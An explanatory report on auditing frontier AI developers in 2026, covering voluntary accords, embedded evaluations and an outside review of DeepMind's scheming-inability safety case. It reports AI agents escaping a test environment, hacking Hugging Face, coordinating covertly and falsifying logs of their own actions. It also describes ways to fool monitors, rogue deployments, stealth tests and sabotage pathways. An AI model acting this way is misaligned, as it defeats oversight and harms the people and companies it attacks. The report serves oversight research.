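The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls over its models, and both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check those controls. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

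Under the accord, the auditor decides something close to compliance, but against a looser standard than in Illinois, where an auditor can hold a company to its published framework. According to Mascellino, the accord's controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will still largely decide how well a control has to work.

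News reports also differ on the auditor's task. In Mascellino's account, the auditor assesses the controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether the AI systems work as their designers intended. A control might work even when the model does not behave as intended, as when a monitor catches every attempt by a model to hack another company. A model might also work as its designers intended and still be dangerous, for example because they wanted it to be good at chemistry and thought too little about who would use it. Auditors would be wise to settle the wording in their contracts. Testing the controls or the model with the auditor's own methods would count as robustness, and checking the company's records would count as confirmation. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows both kinds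 of work.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its text mentions that laws may follow. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

A voluntary promise can still be useful to an auditor, because breaking it is evidence about a company's integrity. A signatory that still has no outside auditor in late 2027 will owe the public an explanation. The accord itself carries no penalty, but a company that falsely claimed its controls had passed an outside audit might break the state laws against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

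Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the purpose was to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices, which is again a question about compliance.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires an audit of a frontier developer's safety claims. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained earlier in 2026 that "No independent auditors verify their safety claims". Trahan also said that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong.

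*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would have to decide whether the model was safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, leaving officials to judge danger without a fixed measure.

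None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit requirement would probably remain in force. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord would not qualify because it imposes no requirements.

### What a British nuclear regulator asks

The mandate of Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), covers both the safety case and the organisation that wrote it. Nobody can run a nuclear power station in Britain without an ONR licence. The operator writes the safety case, and ONR's specialist inspectors assess it, choosing which parts to examine closely rather than checking every page. The operator may also need ONR's consent before important steps, such as restarting a reactor after a planned maintenance shutdown.

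The inspectors judge the operator's argument against published principles that the operator does not choose, including numerical targets. A site's total risk of accidents that could kill 100 or more people should be no higher than one in 100,000 per year, and the objective is one in ten million. Even if a site meets the first figure, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

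ONR also assesses whether the operator is fit to run the site. The last of the licence's 36 standard conditions requires the operator to have adequate money and staff and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. An operator that wants to cut its engineering team must first consider how that would affect safety. ONR expects operators to be "intelligent customers", which means knowing enough to judge the work they buy from contractors. An auditor could apply a similar test to the Heron company by checking whether anyone on its staff could spot a flaw in the questions that the hired chemists wrote.

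This is a thorough check of competence, one of the three qualities. ONR does not need to show that an operator cares about the people living nearby, because it can refuse permission and take the operator to court.

This system would not transfer to frontier AI unchanged. ONR has hundreds of staff and deals with designs that take years to build, while AI developers release new models every few months. Engineers can also estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe with similar confidence, so a numerical target would be much harder to apply. Checks on the organisation would be easier to adopt because they don't need a formula. For example, an auditor could notice that a developer has lost half its biology testers since the last review, and the Illinois requirement to assess internal controls already gives the auditor a reason to report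 it.

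## Settling access, independence and the right to publish

The law gives ONR's inspectors their access, but an auditor of a frontier AI developer usually has to negotiate for it. Before the review starts, the two sides agree what the auditor may see, who pays and what the public will read. Bad terms on any of these can hide a danger. If the company behind Heron lets its auditor read summaries but not test logs, the auditor will not learn that the model gave dangerous help in 4 of 50 trials. If the auditor gets the logs but the contract lets the company delete any confidential figure, that result will not reach the public.

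*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels don't measure how safe the developer is, so an audit with a high AAL could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is careless.

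At AAL-1, which was the best current practice when the paper came out in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors take less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

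An AAL-1 audit of Heron might show that the model the company supplied fails the chemists' questions, but the auditor would have to take the company's word that the website runs the same model. An AAL-2 audit might also establish who approved the release and what they had read. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company kept a second, worse set of results.

Every audit possible today could therefore miss serious deception. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce contributed to the paper and have an interest in demand for deeper audits, so it is worth checking whether the extra access helps auditors find anything. The first few trials suggest that it does.

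Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Working inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's controls and procedures, which testing the model alone does not reveal.

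The main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A test of the finished product could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In an embedded assessment, the auditor gets employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the auditor about the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They recommend combining evidence from systems, staff and documents because each can expose gaps in the others. At the Heron company, a written procedure might require fifty attempts per question, a tester might admit that the team usually stopped at ten, and the logs would show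 how many attempts the team made.

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions for the developer and the auditor to settle in advance. The last column below gives an example of what a poor answer to each question could hide.

| Question | Main options | What a poor choice could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems and practices will the auditor examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, restrictions on those agents, the models' alignment | A weakness just outside the agreed scope |
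| How will the auditor gather information? | Direct use of systems, contact with staff, documents | A gap between the written procedure and what staff do |
| How long will the work last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, a permanent presence | Problems that surface after the last day |
| When will it happen? | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Bad periods, if the developer invites auditors only when it expects good news |
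| What terms will govern it? | Access rights, security rules, safeguards for independence, legal protection | A finding that the auditor softened to keep future work or avoid a lawsuit |
| What will the public get? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | The findings themselves, or the evidence behind them |
| Who will hear about serious concerns? | No one in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government | A danger that managers have decided to live with |

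Charnock and colleagues favour a permanent auditor presence and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer would grant requests for relevant information by default and give the auditor its reasons for any refusal. They cite American nuclear power plants as a precedent, because each has at least two resident government inspectors.

Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors access, since an auditor in the building may overhear commercial secrets and a court might later force the auditor to hand over notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, limits on what leaves the building and waiting periods before an auditor can join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an auditor could pose less risk of a leak than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

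Embedding an auditor can also distort the evidence, because staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the auditor can't see. In case the auditor grows too lenient, Charnock et al. propose that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings. They conclude that the benefits of embedding substantially outweigh the risks. That may well be right, but there had been only two such assessments when they wrote, both short.

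### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, to find its weaknesses (a practice called red-teaming). An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration. The METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, both in how much agent activity the monitors covered and in how easily an agent could fool them. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours of hearing about it.

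METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for embedding an auditor, since an outsider testing the finished model would have had little chance of finding the flaw. But one person could cover only part of the monitoring system in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues say METR did not report testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, so it is unclear whether a person would have read the alarm in time. They also found no sign of a formal procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix the problems.

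The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated why the agents had behaved this way. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after the company agreed to extra visits to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts.

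The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review. To read every entry in six eight-hour days, each would have had to read more than two a second. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, those agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions.

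More generous terms would have solved some of these problems. OpenAI could have let the investigators question the model, and a longer visit would have let them check more of the AI agents' work. But no contract could have restored the missing records. An auditor who negotiates full access to a company's logs should also ask how complete the logs are and whether the AI agents can alter them.

OpenAI later hosted a longer exercise. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing its internal monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities, according to the October entry in METR's list of updates. At both companies, a very small team found weaknesses the developer had missed. The teams had looked at only part of what there was to examine, so the number of weaknesses they found is probably a poor guide to how many exist.

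### The right to leave without anyone knowing

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR settled the publication terms in advance. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and non-public information about how the company used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

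METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. But until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had left.

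In a hypothetical pilot on these terms, six companies join and three have serious weaknesses. Two of those three expect the questions to expose their weaknesses, so they withdraw. The published report covers the remaining four companies and shows serious weaknesses at one of them, when the true figure was half of those that joined. Every sentence in the report could still be accurate. Nothing suggests that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but under its terms readers could not have distinguished a company that withdrew from one that never took part.

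An exit right also gives the developer leverage during the review, because the auditor knows that demanding too much could end it. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version in which the developer can block publication of the findings, but the auditor still announces that the review took place, along with its purpose and date. Readers could then at least ask why there was no report.

The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note, so readers can't assume that a passage is complete because the report mentions no redaction there.

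### The missing evidence of November

In its next big assessment, METR explained much more clearly what readers were not seeing. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

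METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

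Readers can dispute those numbers because METR published them, but much of the other evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

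Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid giving rival developers confidential details that would speed up their work. This may be a good reason. If the report explained how Anthropic had doubled its pace, rivals could copy the method, and the audit would have sped up the race. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without seeing the redacted material.

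METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and these tell readers who trust METR something important, but other readers have little way of checking them. This is a bigger problem because another expert might have interpreted the hidden evidence differently. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

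Such caveats also tend to be left out. AP (2026) did not mention the redactions in its story's one-sentence summary, which said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an independent monitoring group.

METR used the same access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). So the arrangement did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic.

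One remedy for redaction is to give the full report to someone who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted version to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to everyone else. The public still could not check the evidence, but METR's staff would not be the only outsiders who had seen it.

### Promises and contracts

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. A developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding only because it was unfavourable.

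Those limits allow fewer redactions than the terms of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR had started that work a month before Amodei made the proposal, so the two sides may already have settled the terms. The narrower rule might not have changed the result, since information that could help rivals would probably count as commercially sensitive. But it would give grounds for objecting when a company deletes something merely embarrassing.

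Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, which will do quite different jobs.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the systems meant to align or control them, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which the company trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR will choose its own priorities within that run.

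Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

The developers' redaction rights have differed between engagements, and so has the auditor's freedom to tell readers about them:

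| Engagement | What the developer may keep from the public | What the auditor may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Any non-public information about itself, or everything non-public if it leaves | METR noted redactions that it judged highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How significant the redactions were |
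| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

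Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an auditor working under that rule learns about Heron's 4 dangerous answers from the tester who recorded them. If the company declines to confirm the story and the auditor can't find the log, the auditor can't mention them in the public report. The auditor can only say that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstanding, but it makes access to the logs far more valuable than access to the staff.

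The restriction on Transluce is more serious because it covers models that outsiders have no other way to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the public will see results only for released models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

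Transluce will also report every request for access that OpenAI turned down. This term is useful to an auditor judging the developer, because a refusal is an action that readers can ask the developer to explain. One refusal could reflect an honest security concern or a wish to hide something, but several refusals affecting the same test would be harder to explain innocently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He fears that the company is retreating from that pledge and hopes that the pilot is a step towards keeping it. He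 also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

The terms support Mowshowitz's main point. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further requests. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could in principle use it to reject an examiner it found too tough. However, the pledge is only a few months old, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If the terms of that assessment are similar, Mowshowitz's criticism will be much harder to answer.

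Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme would class this as supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills the developer lacks. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count for little as a check on OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might later sell itself to the developer it works with has a conflict of interest that readers should know about.

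Even good terms on paper can achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight in decisions.

### Who pays, and who needs whom

The clearest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private auditor every year and send the results to the regulator. A factory that disliked one auditor's readings could hire another auditor the next year.

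Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They left 240 factories under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent independent teams to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports.

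Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

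The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central fund. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, and remeasurement meant that a lazy or dishonest auditor might get caught. Either could matter as much as the central fund. The auditors were also reporting a quantity that a second team could measure with an instrument, whereas two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. This makes the result worrying for AI, because it is much harder to catch an auditor slanting a judgement than inventing a number.

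From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire and pay their own auditors, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

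Several assessors avoid the payment problem by charging the developer no fee. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. METR took no fee from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use of their models) and used most of them to analyse data. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need developers' fees to survive.

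But METR also needs access to companies such as Anthropic, which donors cannot provide. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

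A reader of the report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may overstate the imbalance now, since a developer that has publicly promised outside review would be embarrassed if METR withdrew. The disclosure also counts in METR's favour, because a captured auditor would have had reason to keep quiet. METR also publicly rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic still gave it eleven weeks of access later that year.

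None of this proves that METR's judgement was unaffected. METR stands by its conclusions, but people are poor judges of their own bias. A high bar for contesting redactions helps the companies even when every published claim is true. The decision not to compare companies could also hide much weaker monitoring at one of the four, which its users and its regulator would have wanted to know about.

Charnock and colleagues set a minimum standard for independence. Auditors should keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties with the developer, and their payment should not depend on what they find. By this standard, Apollo Research should disclose that it sells a monitor for AI agents, because it will be judging whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. Apollo might notice faults more readily in a system that competes with its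 own product, or it might hope to win OpenAI as a customer.

Other industries also restrict where auditors can work next. Certain senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait one year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Stricter rules would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. A ban on anyone with past ties would exclude much of the available expertise, so Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing and managing such ties.

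The Gujarat reforms would face a similar shortage. A central fund could pay for audits of frontier developers, and an outside body could assign the auditors, but there are so few qualified organisations that a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again. Remeasurement might be the easiest part to copy. Each year, a second team could take a random sample of an auditor's findings and check them against the original logs. The original audit contract would have to require the developer to keep those logs and give the second team access.

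## Testing the argument: the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

An auditor without access to a developer's offices or logs can still test its reasoning if the developer has published it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Their combined expertise covered safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

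### What DeepMind argued

DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It concerns two abilities that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might need. The first is stealth, the ability to get around oversight without arousing suspicion. The second is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applies the same tests to a later model, describes one of the stealth tests and one of the awareness tests. In the stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In the awareness test, the model's own configuration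 file limits it to very short outputs, but its task needs a longer one. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

As the reviewers reconstruct it, the argument runs:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth or lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

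With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, therefore ¬H. The form is valid, because a model that lacks either ability cannot have both. Any fault must lie in the premises or in what the words mean.

DeepMind supported the stealth half of premise 1 by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. It cited expert consensus for the awareness half. Its evidence for premise 2 was five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests.

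### The review method

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Under this method, a safety case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion, and its author has to justify every link between the claims and the evidence. For example, if Heron's developer used the 20% test score to support the claim that the model can't guide anyone through the hardest steps, it would also have to argue that the 300 questions cover those steps. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which the author has to answer or justify accepting.

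Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. Many of the eventual findings were already in those notes, especially those of the more experienced reviewers. Barrett and colleagues say that if DeepMind had been answering questions throughout, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information before going further. A short first reading by experienced reviewers may therefore find much of what a long review would.

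Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the paper's praise for the method deserves some caution. The paper's objections to DeepMind's argument don't depend on that praise, and anyone can check them against DeepMind's text.

### What the claim covers

The reviewers began by asking which decision DeepMind wanted the case to support, but they could not find out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model and its testing, cites the case, which suggests that it mattered to the release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The model was available by early April, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), and DeepMind published the case a month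 later. The company could still have finished the work before the release.

The safety case's scope was also unclear. DeepMind's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", covers every way a misaligned model could do damage, but the paper's reasoning is about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They could not tell whether the case also covered mistakes, or a person misusing a scheming model.

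DeepMind also did not define severe harm. In another paper, its researchers had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, the company has to say how much harm its own claim covers. To proceed, they set their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind may have meant something much worse, in which case some of the reviewers' counterexamples would not count against its claim.

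The safety case also left unclear whether DeepMind was vouching for the language model alone or for the model together with the software that gives it instructions, stores its memories and lets it use tools. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, and noted that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This slightly overstates the gap, since by their own account the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer. But the reviewers have good reason to worry about the other components, which can give the model abilities it lacks on its own. Stored memories could let it build up knowledge of its setting over many sessions, and a series of steps that each look harmless could add up to something a monitor would have stopped.

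DeepMind said the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. The risks of these two deployments would be very different.

The last question about scope was how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. Meanwhile, it was working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the case, such as planning, which makes a model both more useful and better at avoiding detection. Six months later, Gemini 3 Pro still performed broadly like the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges that Google counted.

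### Other routes to severe harm

To catch hazards DeepMind might have left out, the reviewers developed their own risk pathways, step-by-step accounts of how using the model inside Google could lead to severe harm.

In some pathways, a model first weakens Google's defences so that a successor can exploit them. For example, Gemini might help write a tool that scans code for security flaws and make it skip certain files. A colleague might approve the small change because Gemini's code is usually good, and months later a more capable model could use the gap. Other pathways need no bad intent, as when engineers hand over so much work that nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault.

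Premise 1 is most vulnerable to pathways where the model doesn't need both abilities. In one, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords, sends them to an outside location and establishes itself beyond Google's control. The reviewers thought this would require hacking skill and long-term planning, while stealth and awareness would help but not be necessary. They rated the scenario moderately plausible. The Hugging Face break-in three months later was a real failure of this general kind.

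These pathways weaken DeepMind's broad headline claim more than its narrower argument about scheming. A company could reasonably cover careless staff and over-reliance on AI in a separate safety case, as long as it told readers that this one left them out.

### How much proof the claim needs

A claim needs stronger evidence when an error could kill many people than when it concerns a minor fault. The reviewers used three factors from car safety to judge how strong the evidence should be: how severe the harm would be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how well someone could control it once it began. Severity was high by DeepMind's own account. Exposure could be high if all of Google used the model. Control was doubtful because a scheming model would try to avoid it. In an established industry, this combination would call for a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets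 and several independent kinds of evidence. DeepMind had published neither a hazard analysis nor risk targets, and it relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour.

Barrett and colleagues say that safety claims for systems capable of severe harm typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. If a model fails to do something dangerous in all of *n* independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials with no successes. Most models got 50 attempts in Google's published comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, and failing all 50 would show only that a model's success rate is below about 6%.

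An argument from inability can be stronger if it explains why the model fails. A model that lacks the knowledge to perform a necessary step is unlikely to succeed even on the thousandth attempt. But the argument then depends on that explanation, which a test score doesn't provide.

### Checking the logic

Two reviewers went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that AI agents may act too fast for people to oversee, that its human comparison scores came from very few people, and that a company has economic reasons to relax oversight. DeepMind maintained that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these ten doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. They therefore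 do not yet qualify as residual doubts.

The reviewers also objected to the "or" in premise 2, and wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and the same chance that it lacks the necessary awareness, and treats the two as independent. If premise 1 is true, Gemini is safe as long as it lacks at least one ability, and the chance of that is 96%. But if either ability alone would be enough to cause severe harm, Gemini is safe only if it lacks both, and the chance of that is 64%. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on premise 1.

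### Does severe harm take great stealth?

To support premise 1, DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees.

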